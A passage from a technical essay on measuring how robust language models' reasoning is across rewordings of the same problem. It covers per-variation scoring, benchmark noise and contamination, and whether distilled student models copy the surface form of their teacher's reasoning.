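Comparing success rates within each problem can separate failures on particular wordings from errors that are equally likely on every wording. For a given average, the strict score, which is the chance of getting every wording right, is highest when the success rate is the same on all of them. Suppose a model always solves five wordings of a problem but solves the sixth only 40% of the time. Its average is 0.9 and its strict score is 0.4. If its rate were 0.9 on all six wordings, the strict score would be 0.53, so the shortfall is due to the spread. The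 researcher has to make this comparison for each problem before averaging over the benchmark, because otherwise differences between easy and hard problems will distort the result.

The beta-binomial estimate in the AIW study describes the sampling error within a single variation. Nezhurina and colleagues treat the $n$ responses to one variation as tosses of a coin with an unknown chance $p$ of success. They estimate $p$ as the share of right answers, $\hat{p}$, and the variance of that estimate as $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n$. They then choose a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, with this mean and variance. For 36 right answers out of 60, the curve centres on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.063. Each variation has its own curve, so readers can see the spread between variations only by comparing the curves.

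The same family of curves can also measure the spread directly, if the researcher fits a single beta distribution to the rates of all the variations. A beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has the mean $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the variance

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

For model B, the mean is 0.6 and the variance between variations is 0.20, so $\alpha$ = 0.12 and $\beta$ = 0.08. A curve with parameters this small is concentrated near 0 and 1. The share of B's total variance that comes from the wording is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, or 0.83. The fit is rough because there are only six variations, but it quantifies the pattern visible in the AIW plots.

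G-Pass@k, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, is about stability too, but it concerns repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose a model has answered a question $n$ times and was right $c$ times. The measure is the chance that, among $k$ of these answers drawn at random, at least a share $\tau$ are right:

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{\min(c,k)} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

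The researcher then averages this over all questions. With $\tau$ = 1, all $k$ answers must be right. B is far more stable than A by this standard, because B gets three variations right every time, whereas A has almost no chance of 16 right answers in a row. A model can therefore have a high G-Pass@k and still fail every time on some wordings.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to two of DeepSeek's distilled models on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems, with 48 answers per question. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 81.2% when at least half of 16 answers had to be right and 54.5% when all 16 did. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 80.8% and 53.0%. DeepSeek-R1 fell less, from 83.6% to 69.5%, so the distilled models were less consistent than the larger model even on unchanged prompts. The two distilled models scored nearly the same here, although their scores differed widely on AIW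 Friends.

The average is still one of the best ways to rank models on a fixed set of prompts, though it shouldn't be the only score reported. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 models as sets of biased coins with known success rates on 30 questions. Ranking by the average approached the true order with fewer trials than ranking by G-Pass@k or by the chance that all $k$ answers are right. The strict score also requires several successes at once, so it probably needs many samples too.

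### What a test report should contain

The simplest and most useful addition is the correct response rate for each variation, along with the number of samples used to estimate it. Readers can then compute most of the other measures themselves.

Each rate needs an interval that still works near 0 and 1, where failing students' rates often fall. The usual formula gives a variance of zero after 0 right answers out of 60, as if the researcher knew the rate exactly. Hariri and colleagues recommend Bayesian credible intervals, which contain the true rate with a stated probability. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after 0 out of 60 the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.048. After 0 out of 30, the limit is 0.092. Either result would be clearly different from the result on a variation that the same model nearly always solves.

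The average should be reported with two errors, one for these prompts and one for the template they come from. Hariri and colleagues' formula gives the first, because it treats the set of questions as fixed. With 100 samples on each of the six variations, that error is about 0.020 for A and 0.009 for B, so a reader who saw only these figures would trust B's average more. But if the six variations are treated as a sample of all wordings of the puzzle, the error in B's average is about 0.18.

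Two averages aren't enough to show that one model beats another. In *Position*, Oh (2026) suggests also checking the win rate, the size of the lead relative to its variation, and the share of tasks whose removal would reverse the ranking. The same checks work for variations. Suppose B's rate on variation 4 rises to 0.7, which raises its average to 0.617, just ahead of A's.

| Check | Result for B against A | Oh's threshold | Outcome |
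|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variations on which B wins | 4/6 = 0.67 | above 0.6 | Pass |
| Average lead divided by its standard deviation | 0.017 / 0.49 = 0.03 | above 0.2 | Fail |
| Share of variations to remove before the order reverses | 1/6 = 0.17 | above 0.2 | Fail |

Oh applied these checks to ten public leaderboards and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one. The thresholds are conventions, and Oh doesn't propose them as a requirement. The checks also can't reveal a weakness that both models share, so the rates for each variation are still needed.

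A report should print the exact prompts and say how the researchers chose them, since a hand-picked set may be unusually hard or easy. It should give the temperature and token limit, and count responses that never reached an answer separately from wrong answers. Researchers should also read a sample of the responses scored as correct. Nezhurina and colleagues found that some responses from the weaker conventional models contained mistakes that happened to lead to the right number, and they corrected the scores by hand.

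Testing more wordings usually makes the average more accurate than collecting more answers to each wording. If a template has B's spread, 600 answers to six variations leave an error of 0.18 in the average, while two answers to each of 300 variations would leave less than 0.03. Small puzzles may not have that many variations, but then a researcher can test them all. AIW Friends has 98 possible prompts, with up to 7 male and 7 female friends and either group first. Ten answers to each would take 980 responses, and the choice of wordings would no longer affect the average for that template.

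## Does it happen on other tasks and with other kinds of rewording?

In every AIW problem, the solver must count people from someone else's point of view. Other researchers have changed the numbers, phrasing or irrelevant details in contest mathematics and school science questions. Models usually do worse on the changed versions, though the average losses tend to be much smaller than the gaps on AIW. Few of these tests include student models.

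### New numbers

In 2024, GSM-Symbolic turned grade-school word problems into templates. Nezhurina and colleagues found that these problems did not reveal weaknesses in GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B that were obvious on AIW.

Yao and colleagues built VAR-MATH from harder problems, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and the easier 2023 AMC contest. For each problem, they replaced some of the numbers with variables, chose the values each variable may take, and derived a formula by hand for the answer in terms of those variables.

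In one AMC problem, two cities are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from city A at 18 miles per hour, Beth cycles towards her at 12, and the question is how far from A they meet. In the template, Alicia's speed varies between 10 and 20, and Beth's is 30 minus Alicia's. Because their speeds always add up to 30, they always meet after an hour and a half. The answer is therefore 1.5 times Alicia's speed, or 27 miles in the original, and the arithmetic is about equally easy in every version.

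New numbers can also expose a mistake that the original number conceals. Another problem asks for the area of the region

$$\big||x|-a\big|+\big||y|-a\big|\le a$$

with *a* = 1. The area is 8*a*², which is 8. A solver who wrongly arrives at 8*a* also gets 8, but with *a* = 3 the right answer is 72 and the mistake gives 24.

The researchers could make templates from 37 of the 40 AMC problems, 24 of the 30 from AIME 2024 and 25 of the 30 from AIME 2025. They seem to have kept the other AIME problems unchanged, since five questions from each of the 24 templates plus the 6 remaining problems gives the 126 questions they report for 2024. If so, the scores slightly understate the effect of new numbers.

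The table shows some of the results for AIME 2024, in percent. The strict score requires a right answer to every version of a problem.

| Model | Original problems | Average over versions | Strict score | Relative fall, original to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 15.8 | 13.4 | 4.3 | 72.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 62.3 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 41.7 |
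| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.5 | 39.0 | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 | 42.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 29.2 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 | 15.1 |
| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 14.9 |

Yao and colleagues report that the small models' scores fell by an average of 47.9% on the AMC, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025 under strict scoring. They describe these models as trained with reinforcement learning (RL), but the averages include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an untuned base model that did very badly. Without it, the average falls are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

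Even these figures are little evidence of sensitivity to numbers. Light-R1-7B-DS had almost the same average on the new versions of AIME 2024 as on the originals, and its strict score could be low simply because it makes random errors. A model that always solves 18% of the problems and solves another 32% seven times out of ten, whatever the numbers, would average 40.4%. Its strict score over five versions would be 0.18 + 0.32 × 0.7⁵, or 23.4%. Both are very close to the measured scores. Oat-Zero-7B's average, however, fell by a third, which the strict scoring rule can't explain.

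The larger models look much steadier on the strict score. Over the three contests, it fell by between 4% and 25% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek-R1, and by between 7% and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. For the two 32-billion-parameter models trained with RL, it fell by between 24% and 48%. But the larger models can lose this advantage on the plain average. On AIME 2025, changing the numbers lowered the average by 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 6.8% for o4-mini-high, compared with 7.3% for Light-R1-7B-DS and 2.4% for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Much of the larger models' steadiness on the strict score therefore comes from making fewer errors of any kind.

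Yao and colleagues didn't test any of DeepSeek's distilled models as released. Two of the models they tested, Light-R1-7B-DS and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, were probably trained further from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, though they describe both only as RL models. These two had the smallest average drops in score of the five 7-billion-parameter RL models in all three contests. If they did start from that distilled model, distillation didn't leave them unusually sensitive to new numbers in contest problems.

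### Paraphrases and new stories

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested the effect of paraphrasing with about 600 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a challenging part. Two conventional models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered the questions, and each paraphrased them for the other, while the answer options stayed the same.

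Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on the easy questions and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the challenging ones. Mistral's fell from 0.84 to 0.74 and from 0.75 to 0.69. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong.

Faulty paraphrases may account for part of the drop. Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some had added or omitted information, and calls such cases occasional. If a faulty paraphrase leaves Qwen guessing among four options, its accuracy on that question falls from 0.90 to 0.25. If about 9% of the paraphrases were faulty in this way, they would produce the whole drop of 0.06 on the easy questions.

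Neither model is a student, but Guha and colleagues made OpenThinker3-7B from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so some sensitivity to phrasing may be present before distillation. However, the test is a poor guide to how a student would perform, because it didn't let the models reason before answering.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for rewordings that make questions harder for models. They had 35 models answer 2,000 mathematics questions and used the results to train a program that predicts which of two questions is harder for models. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite questions, rewarding it for questions that the program ranked as harder than the originals and that another model judged to be correct.

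Many of the rewrites add steps or constraints, so they are new problems. But for one analysis, the researchers kept only the rewrites that need the same depth of reasoning as the originals, and grouped them by how well ten models had done on those originals.

Accuracy fell by about 11 points on the easy questions (from 80% to 69%), 13 on the medium ones (to 56%), and 19 on the hard ones (to 44%). Answers went from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right. Li and colleagues report a *p*-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ from McNemar's test, which compares those two counts. The test assumes the pairs of answers are independent. If several models answered the same rewrites, as seems likely, one badly written question could produce several failures, and the evidence would be weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

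The drops are larger than on ARC, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary paraphrasing. The rewriting model had learned to produce questions that models fail, and it can change numbers and add irrelevant information as well as rephrase. It can also introduce mistakes. In one check, GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of its unfiltered questions to be correct. For the final benchmarks, the researchers used GPT-5 to remove faulty questions and then checked the rest by hand.

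Three of DeepSeek's distilled models were among the 35 models used to help calibrate difficulty. But Li and colleagues don't name the models that produced the surface-rewrite scores, so we can't tell from these results how distilled models respond to paraphrase.

The original AIW puzzle can be roughly compared with AIW Friends, which changes the story from siblings to friends. Nezhurina and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all conventional models, had different success rates on the two versions. AIW Friends also has an extra sentence, so the new story may not be the only cause.

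### Irrelevant sentences

One test of irrelevant sentences does include one of DeepSeek's distilled models. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for short additions that would make a model fail on any mathematics problem. They had GPT-4o modify problems repeatedly until DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 had solved. DeepSeek-R1 also failed on 114 of the modified problems that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong.

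The researchers then checked the successful modifications by hand and found that only 60% kept the meaning of the original problem. So a language model told to preserve a question's meaning can often change it, at least when it is also being used to make another model fail.

From the remaining modifications, they picked three sentences that can follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 problems from nine sources and gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table shows how many times more often each model went wrong with each sentence than without one, assuming that the published columns follow the order in which the researchers list the sentences.

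| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The abstract says that the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but no single sentence had that large an effect on either model, regardless of which column reports the cat remark.

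The headline result, the tripling in the last row, may largely reflect how the researchers counted errors. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 1.5% without an added sentence and 4.5% when a failure with any of the three added sentences counted as an error. If the sentences had no effect and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts would be 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. For the student, the same calculation gives 8.3%, and the measured rate was 8.0%.

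Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so three runs without any added sentence would probably produce somewhat lower error rates than these. This suggests the sentences may have done some harm, as do the separate results for the advice on saving. Still, the effect is small in absolute terms. On 225 problems, an error rate of 1.5% is three or four wrong answers, and doubling it adds three or four more.

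The advice on saving is also less irrelevant than the remark about cats. In one published example, Kim opens a shop and the question is how much revenue she makes per month, so a reader might briefly wonder whether her savings matter. The third sentence is a misleading hint, so it tests whether a suggestion can mislead a model as well as whether the model ignores useless text.

Rajeev and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the student less robust, because its combined error rate was 8.0% and its teacher's was 4.5%. But the student already made nearly twice as many errors as its teacher without the added sentences, and its errors grew by a slightly smaller factor when they were added. Response length is better evidence of a difference. With an added sentence, 15.3% of the student's responses were more than four times as long as its original responses, compared with 4.8% for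 DeepSeek-R1 and 3.0% for o3-mini. Some of this is ordinary variation, since two responses to the same prompt also differ in length, but the student seems to have been much more prone to very long detours.

### Newer and larger models

Li and colleagues also gave their full set of rewritten contest problems to 23 models, the newest from August 2025. These rewrites mix surface changes with real increases in difficulty, and each model answered each question only once. A model whose score barely drops has still coped with both kinds of change.

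On the 30 problems from AIME 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini solved as many rewrites as originals. Grok-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B each solved one fewer, GPT-5 two fewer, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode three fewer and GLM-4.5 four fewer. Conventional models fared worse, with Llama 3.1 405B dropping from seven right answers to two and Llama 4 Scout from nine to one.

The relative drop averaged 21.73% across all the models, but weak models inflate that average. Qwen3-0.6B went from three right answers to one, a 67% drop. GPT-5 also got two fewer problems right, but its drop was only 7%.

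Size alone doesn't keep a model's score steady when problems are rewritten. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as the 70B version. It solved seven of the original problems and the 70B version solved six, but each solved only two of the rewritten ones. In VAR-MATH, DAPO-Qwen-32B lost about the same share of its AIME 2024 score under strict scoring as the two best 7-billion-parameter models. The steadiest models in both tests are large or closed reasoning models, which differ from the others in training as well as size.

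Steadiness on one test also doesn't reliably carry over to another. o3-mini lost almost nothing on the rewritten contest problems and was among the steadiest models on AIW Friends, but its success on Colleague Circles depended heavily on a single number. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested 15 open models with distractions placed in the reasoning instead of the question, and found that models with higher benchmark scores were often more fragile.

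The student models in these tests and in the AIW studies date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may handle rewording more consistently, but we can't tell from the results for large models such as GPT-5.

### How common could all-or-nothing failures be?

An average drop of 0.06, as on ARC, could mean that a model became slightly less reliable on every question or that it went from always right to always wrong on 6% of them. Navarro Carranza collected one answer per question and one paraphrase, so the results can't distinguish the two cases.

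VAR-MATH's scores at least limit the share of problems on which a model can behave like the invented model B, which averages 0.6 over a problem's versions but never solves at least one of them. Each such problem adds 0.6 to the total behind the average score and nothing to the total behind the strict score. No problem can have a higher strict score than average score, so the share of such problems is at most the gap between the model's two scores divided by 0.6.

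Light-R1-7B-DS averaged 75.8% on the AMC, with a strict score of 54.9%, so at most 35% of the problems can follow B's pattern. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the limit is 5% on the AMC and 23% on AIME 2025. The true shares are probably well below these limits, because random errors also widen the gap between the average and strict scores. So for these two models, most contest mathematics problems do not produce failures as stark as those on AIW Friends, although a sizeable minority could.

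## How much is measurement noise or leaked test problems?

Two possible explanations don't depend on how the student models reason. Score differences between variations of a problem might come from how researchers ran the tests, and the high benchmark scores might come from test problems the models had already seen in training.

### How far test settings move a student's score

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed one test setting at a time for four of DeepSeek's distilled models and measured how much the scores moved. With their default settings and 64 answers per question, their AIME 2024 scores were close to those DeepSeek published. The 1.5B model scored 31.2%, compared with DeepSeek's 28.9%, and the other three were within 1.1 points. The distilled models' high averages are therefore reproducible.

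The table shows the largest change in score for each setting, in percentage points. Where a row covers several tests, it gives the largest change on any of them.

| Setting | Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (highest minus lowest of 16) | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 18.4 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 10.8 |
| Version of the dataset | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Instruction before or after the question | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
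| Order of the answer options | GPQA Diamond | 9.5 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Position of the right answer | GPQA Diamond | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| One graphics processor or two | All three | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | not tested |

The seed is the number that starts the random generator used to pick tokens. Zhu and colleagues ran every question 16 times with each seed, and the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 41.7% to 65.0%. But runs with the same seed are largely copies of each other. For the two smaller models, the score always stopped changing after one or two runs, so each of their scores reflects only one or two independent attempts at 30 questions. Without a fixed seed, the 7B model's scores on 64 single runs ranged even more widely, from 36.7% to 70.0%, so the seed's large effect looks like chance variation on a short test.

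More samples reduce this luck. After four runs, the 1.5B model averaged 25.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.2% after 64. Zhu and colleagues calculate how many runs, $N$, are needed to bring the average within $\epsilon$ points of the true value with 90% confidence:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, the reported 116 runs needed for a margin of one point imply that $s$ is about 6.5 points. An average over 64 runs has a standard error of 0.8 points, so two such averages typically differ by about a point by chance.

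This is a better standard for judging the small effects in the table than the one Zhu and colleagues used. They reran their default setup and took the difference between the two results as the normal amount of noise. On AIME 2024, that difference was 0.0 for 18 of the 20 models. Independent runs would almost never agree so closely, so the second run probably reused the first one's random numbers. The effects of moving the instruction or adding a graphics processor, none above 2 points, may therefore be mostly noise.

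Some versions of the dataset include the code that draws a figure, and others leave it out. In one AIME 2025 problem, about colouring the edges of a two-by-two grid, the version without the figure also omits the sentence introducing an example. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score changed by up to 3.9 points between versions, which is too much for sampling luck alone. Something else may also have varied, because a separate estimate for the same model, apparently with the default settings, gave 53.9% instead of 56.6%.

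On a 30-question test, 3.9 points correspond to 1.17 questions. If only five questions had figures, the model's success rate on those five would have to change by 23 points on average to produce that difference. A modest shift in a benchmark score can therefore come from large changes on a few problems.

The order of the answers matters much more. In the default setup for GPQA Diamond, the right answer always came first, and models scored 3 to 12 points lower when it came second, third or fourth. With 198 questions and 64 runs, luck would move the score by less than a point, so these drops are real. They are an example of sensitivity to wording, since the order of the options has nothing to do with the science.

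Scores also vary between runs for models other than DeepSeek's students. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times for 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1 but none of its students, and for ten ways of organising a model's reasoning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of paired runs. The best way of organising the reasoning beat the next best in only 77%, so a single run can easily put two systems in the wrong order. According to *ReasonBENCH*, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) raised the same concern, reporting that rankings could shift with seeds, sampling settings, prompt format and hardware.

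In Potatmitis and colleagues' tests, results still varied between runs at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. But runs seldom differed much overall. Differences between runs explained only 0.6% of the variance in individual results for models and 1.2% for ways of organising reasoning. Tasks, questions and systems explained most of the rest, and about a quarter remained unexplained, which would include luck on individual questions.

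### Could noise produce the AIW pattern?

Sampling error can't produce a gap as large as a model solving one version of a problem almost always and another almost never, even if researchers test dozens of models and pick the most striking case. With 100 samples, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. If a model's true rate on a variation were 0.5, the chance of 10 or fewer right answers in 100 would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With 30 samples, the minimum in the AIW study, the chance of 3 or fewer right answers would still be only about 4 in a million.

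Measurement noise could produce smaller gaps. On Colleague Circles, Nezhurina and colleagues report that o1-preview scored below 0.6 on one variation and above 0.8 on another. If its true rate were 0.7 on all six variations, its best and worst measured rates would still differ by an average of 0.21 with 30 samples per variation, or 0.12 with 100. We therefore need to know how many samples lie behind each rate to judge whether o1-preview is really sensitive to the change between variations.

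These calculations assume independent samples. If a test script sent all 100 requests for a variation with the same seed, the model might write the same trace 100 times. Each variation would then score 0 or 1 whatever the true rate, and the average over six variations would be a multiple of 1/6. On AIW Friends, s1.1-32B averaged 0.698 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 0.107. Neither is a multiple of 1/6, so the samples can't all have been copies. Counting the distinct texts among the released responses would show how many were copies.

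Samples can also share a fault if researchers collect all the responses to one variation in one session and the provider changes its servers before the next session. Sending the variations in random order would prevent this. The other settings in the table are less of a worry. Researchers normally keep them the same for every variation, so a setting could produce the AIW pattern only if it harmed one variation far more than another.

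Truncated output could lower the score on one version of a puzzle, no matter how many samples the researchers take. If that version makes the student model write much longer traces, more of them will reach the token limit and count as wrong. Researchers can check for this by counting the cut-off responses for each version. If 2% of the responses are right and 5% are cut off, a higher limit could raise the success rate to 7% at most. If 90% are cut off, the score mostly reflects the length of the traces.

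A program that extracts answers can also favour one variation. A student model may write a provisional answer in the requested format, keep reasoning and then give a different one. If the program scores the first marked answer instead of the last, it would create a false gap when provisional answers tend to be right on one variation and wrong on another. Researchers can score the same responses with a second program and read every response where the two scores differ.

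The chat template is a third possible source of trouble. It consists of the markers that software puts around a prompt so that the model can distinguish the user's text from its own. With the wrong markers, a student might skip its reasoning and succeed only on the variations where a quick guess is right. Researchers can print the exact text that reaches the model and compare it with the developer's template. They can also run a benchmark with a known result on the same installation. If R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores about 72% on AIME 2024 there, the installation is probably sound. These checks would be especially useful for that model because its near-zero score on AIW Friends is unexplained.

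### What leaked problems can explain

Contamination can inflate a benchmark score and make failures on new wordings look more surprising than they should. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of the 100 problems in a test and can solve half of the others. It scores 70%, but on new problems of the same kind it would score only 50%.

Leakage is a concern for the contest problems developers use to test student models. According to Robert and Qader, AIME 2024 problems are partly present in training data, and some models can complete half of them from memory while failing on benchmarks released after their training. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released its distilled models, so those models can't have trained on it. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' default results for both years, in percent.

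| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.2 | 52.0 | 17.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8 | 56.6 | 15.2 |

Contamination of the older test or harder problems in 2025 could each explain part of the drop. Either way, the three larger students solved at least 40% of a contest they had never seen, so memorisation can't explain all their success. VAR-MATH also provides evidence against simple memorisation, at least for Light-R1-7B-DS, whose average on AIME 2024 hardly fell when the numbers in the problems were changed.

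### The AIW experiment on leakage

Nezhurina and colleagues used their own puzzle to look for signs of contamination. They published the original AIW problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The new model was right nearly every time on all four variations and on a version with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on AIW Extended, a version the researchers had not yet published when the model came out. In one variation of AIW Extended, Alice has 3 sisters and a brother called Bob, Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, because Bob is her brother too.

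To test whether leaked problems could cause such a pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on problems generated from the original template, mixed with general instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never solved the original puzzle. Afterwards, it solved most variations nearly every time and did well on the version with Bob, but it still failed on AIW Extended.

This shows that training on a puzzle can produce the pattern seen in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that the puzzle was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data. The puzzle would have had only a few weeks to enter that data, and Llama trained on many problems from the template, which is much more exposure than a stray copy of a paper would provide.

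AIW Extended may also be harder than the original puzzle. Claude 3 Opus averaged about 0.5 on the original but did very badly on AIW Extended, and a leak can't explain that drop because the model came out in March 2024, before the puzzle was public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be a better model for which the original is easy and the extended version is still difficult. It also outscored Claude 3 Opus on AIW Plus, with close to 0.4 against less than 0.2, though Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that leaked problems helped there too.

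How strongly the pattern suggests a leak depends on how often it would appear without one. If 90% of models with a leak and 45% of models without one would show the pattern, seeing it only doubles the odds of a leak. These percentages are invented, but Claude 3 Opus's results suggest that the rate without a leak isn't small.

The wrong answers could provide better evidence. The next table shows the answers that the original puzzle's rule, the number of sisters plus one, would give on the four main variations of AIW Extended, and the answers that would result from the more ordinary mistake of forgetting to count Bob.

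| Alice's sisters | Bob's brothers | Right answer | Sisters plus one | Forget Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the fine-tuned Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both tended to answer 4, 3, 2 and 4, that would suggest both had learned a rule from the original template. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered 6, 2, 4 and 1, it would be making much the same mistake as conventional models did when they left Alice out on the original.

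Training on the template made Llama succeed on most of its variations, so a student trained on the whole template should tend to solve its variations more consistently. A student that solves two versions of AIW Friends and fails a third therefore doesn't appear to have been trained on the template, though it might have memorised a few individual prompts. Researchers could test for this with new pairs of numbers, since the study uses only six of the 98 possible prompts.

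### Can distillation data carry test problems to a student?

The simplest way for test problems to leak into the training data is through the questions, since the contests and forums they come from may include test problems or close copies. The student model then learns a worked solution as well as an answer, perhaps several times. Questions written by a language model carry the same risk, because the model may reproduce a problem from its own training data.

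Guha and colleagues removed near-duplicates of benchmark questions from their OpenThoughts data. Such filters usually compare text, for example by discarding any training question that shares a run of 13 words with a test question. They catch exact copies but can miss reworded ones. The original problem about Omar's rolls and the version with new numbers share at most eight words in a row, "rolls. How many rolls does he have left?" The original and the paraphrase share only four, "Omar buys 3 bags". A filter set to eight words would catch the version with new numbers but miss the paraphrase, and it would also discard unrelated questions that end the same way.

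A reworded copy of a test problem that gets into the student's training data would probably raise its benchmark score. If the starting model had already seen the original, the copy might also make the student less sensitive to wording on that problem. Leaks of this kind therefore explain high averages better than they explain failures on particular versions.

Filtering the distillation data also doesn't remove what the starting model already knows. Most of the students here started from Qwen models. Robert and Qader point out that even training with a random signal can raise the benchmark scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models, and they attribute this to Qwen's earlier training. Part of a student's gain on a familiar benchmark may therefore come from bringing out what its starting model had already learned, including leaked problems.

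For AIW, there is less reason to suspect the distillation data. The student that did best on Friends, s1.1-32B, was trained on 1,000 questions, which are public and which Nezhurina and colleagues describe as unrelated to their puzzles. Outsiders can't search the roughly 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, so testing on new problems is the only practical way to measure how much leaked problems raised those students' scores.

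## Do students copy the form of the teacher's reasoning without its substance?

OpenThinker-32B nearly always solves one version of AIW Friends and almost never solves another, and neither noise nor leaked problems can explain the difference. The cause might be its training, because a student model that learns to predict its teacher's next words may learn what careful reasoning looks like without learning why each step follows from the last. This hypothesis has three steps, and each leads to a prediction.

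| Step | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 1. In training, the student learns which reasoning moves usually follow which surface cues, such as a stock phrase or the order of the numbers. | Students should pick up the teacher's typical moves easily, even from traces with wrong content. |
| 2. In use, a familiar cue calls up a routine that suits the problem. | Success rates should be higher on wordings that resemble the training problems. |
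| 3. A small change calls up another routine, or the student applies the usual routine to the wrong numbers. | The same mistake should recur, and it should predict which variations fail and with which wrong answer. |

Suppose a student has learned from many problems like the one about Omar's rolls to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. On the original, this gives 6 × 3 − 2 = 16. If the problem is reworded as "Omar eats 2 of the rolls he bought in 3 bags of 6. How many are left?", the answer is still 16, but the routine gives 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. The trace could look equally orderly both times.

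Copying form isn't enough to produce this pattern. A student with a poor grasp of the substance might fail equally often on every wording, with no spread between variations. The hypothesis needs all three steps to explain the spread.

### Training on damaged traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether students can learn from traces with wrong content. They started with 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They damaged the traces in several ways, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

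| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| No sentences with words such as "wait" | 63.0 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the training traces lowered the score by 4.3 points, while shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training. The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the starting model, but the model's four scores average 54.2.

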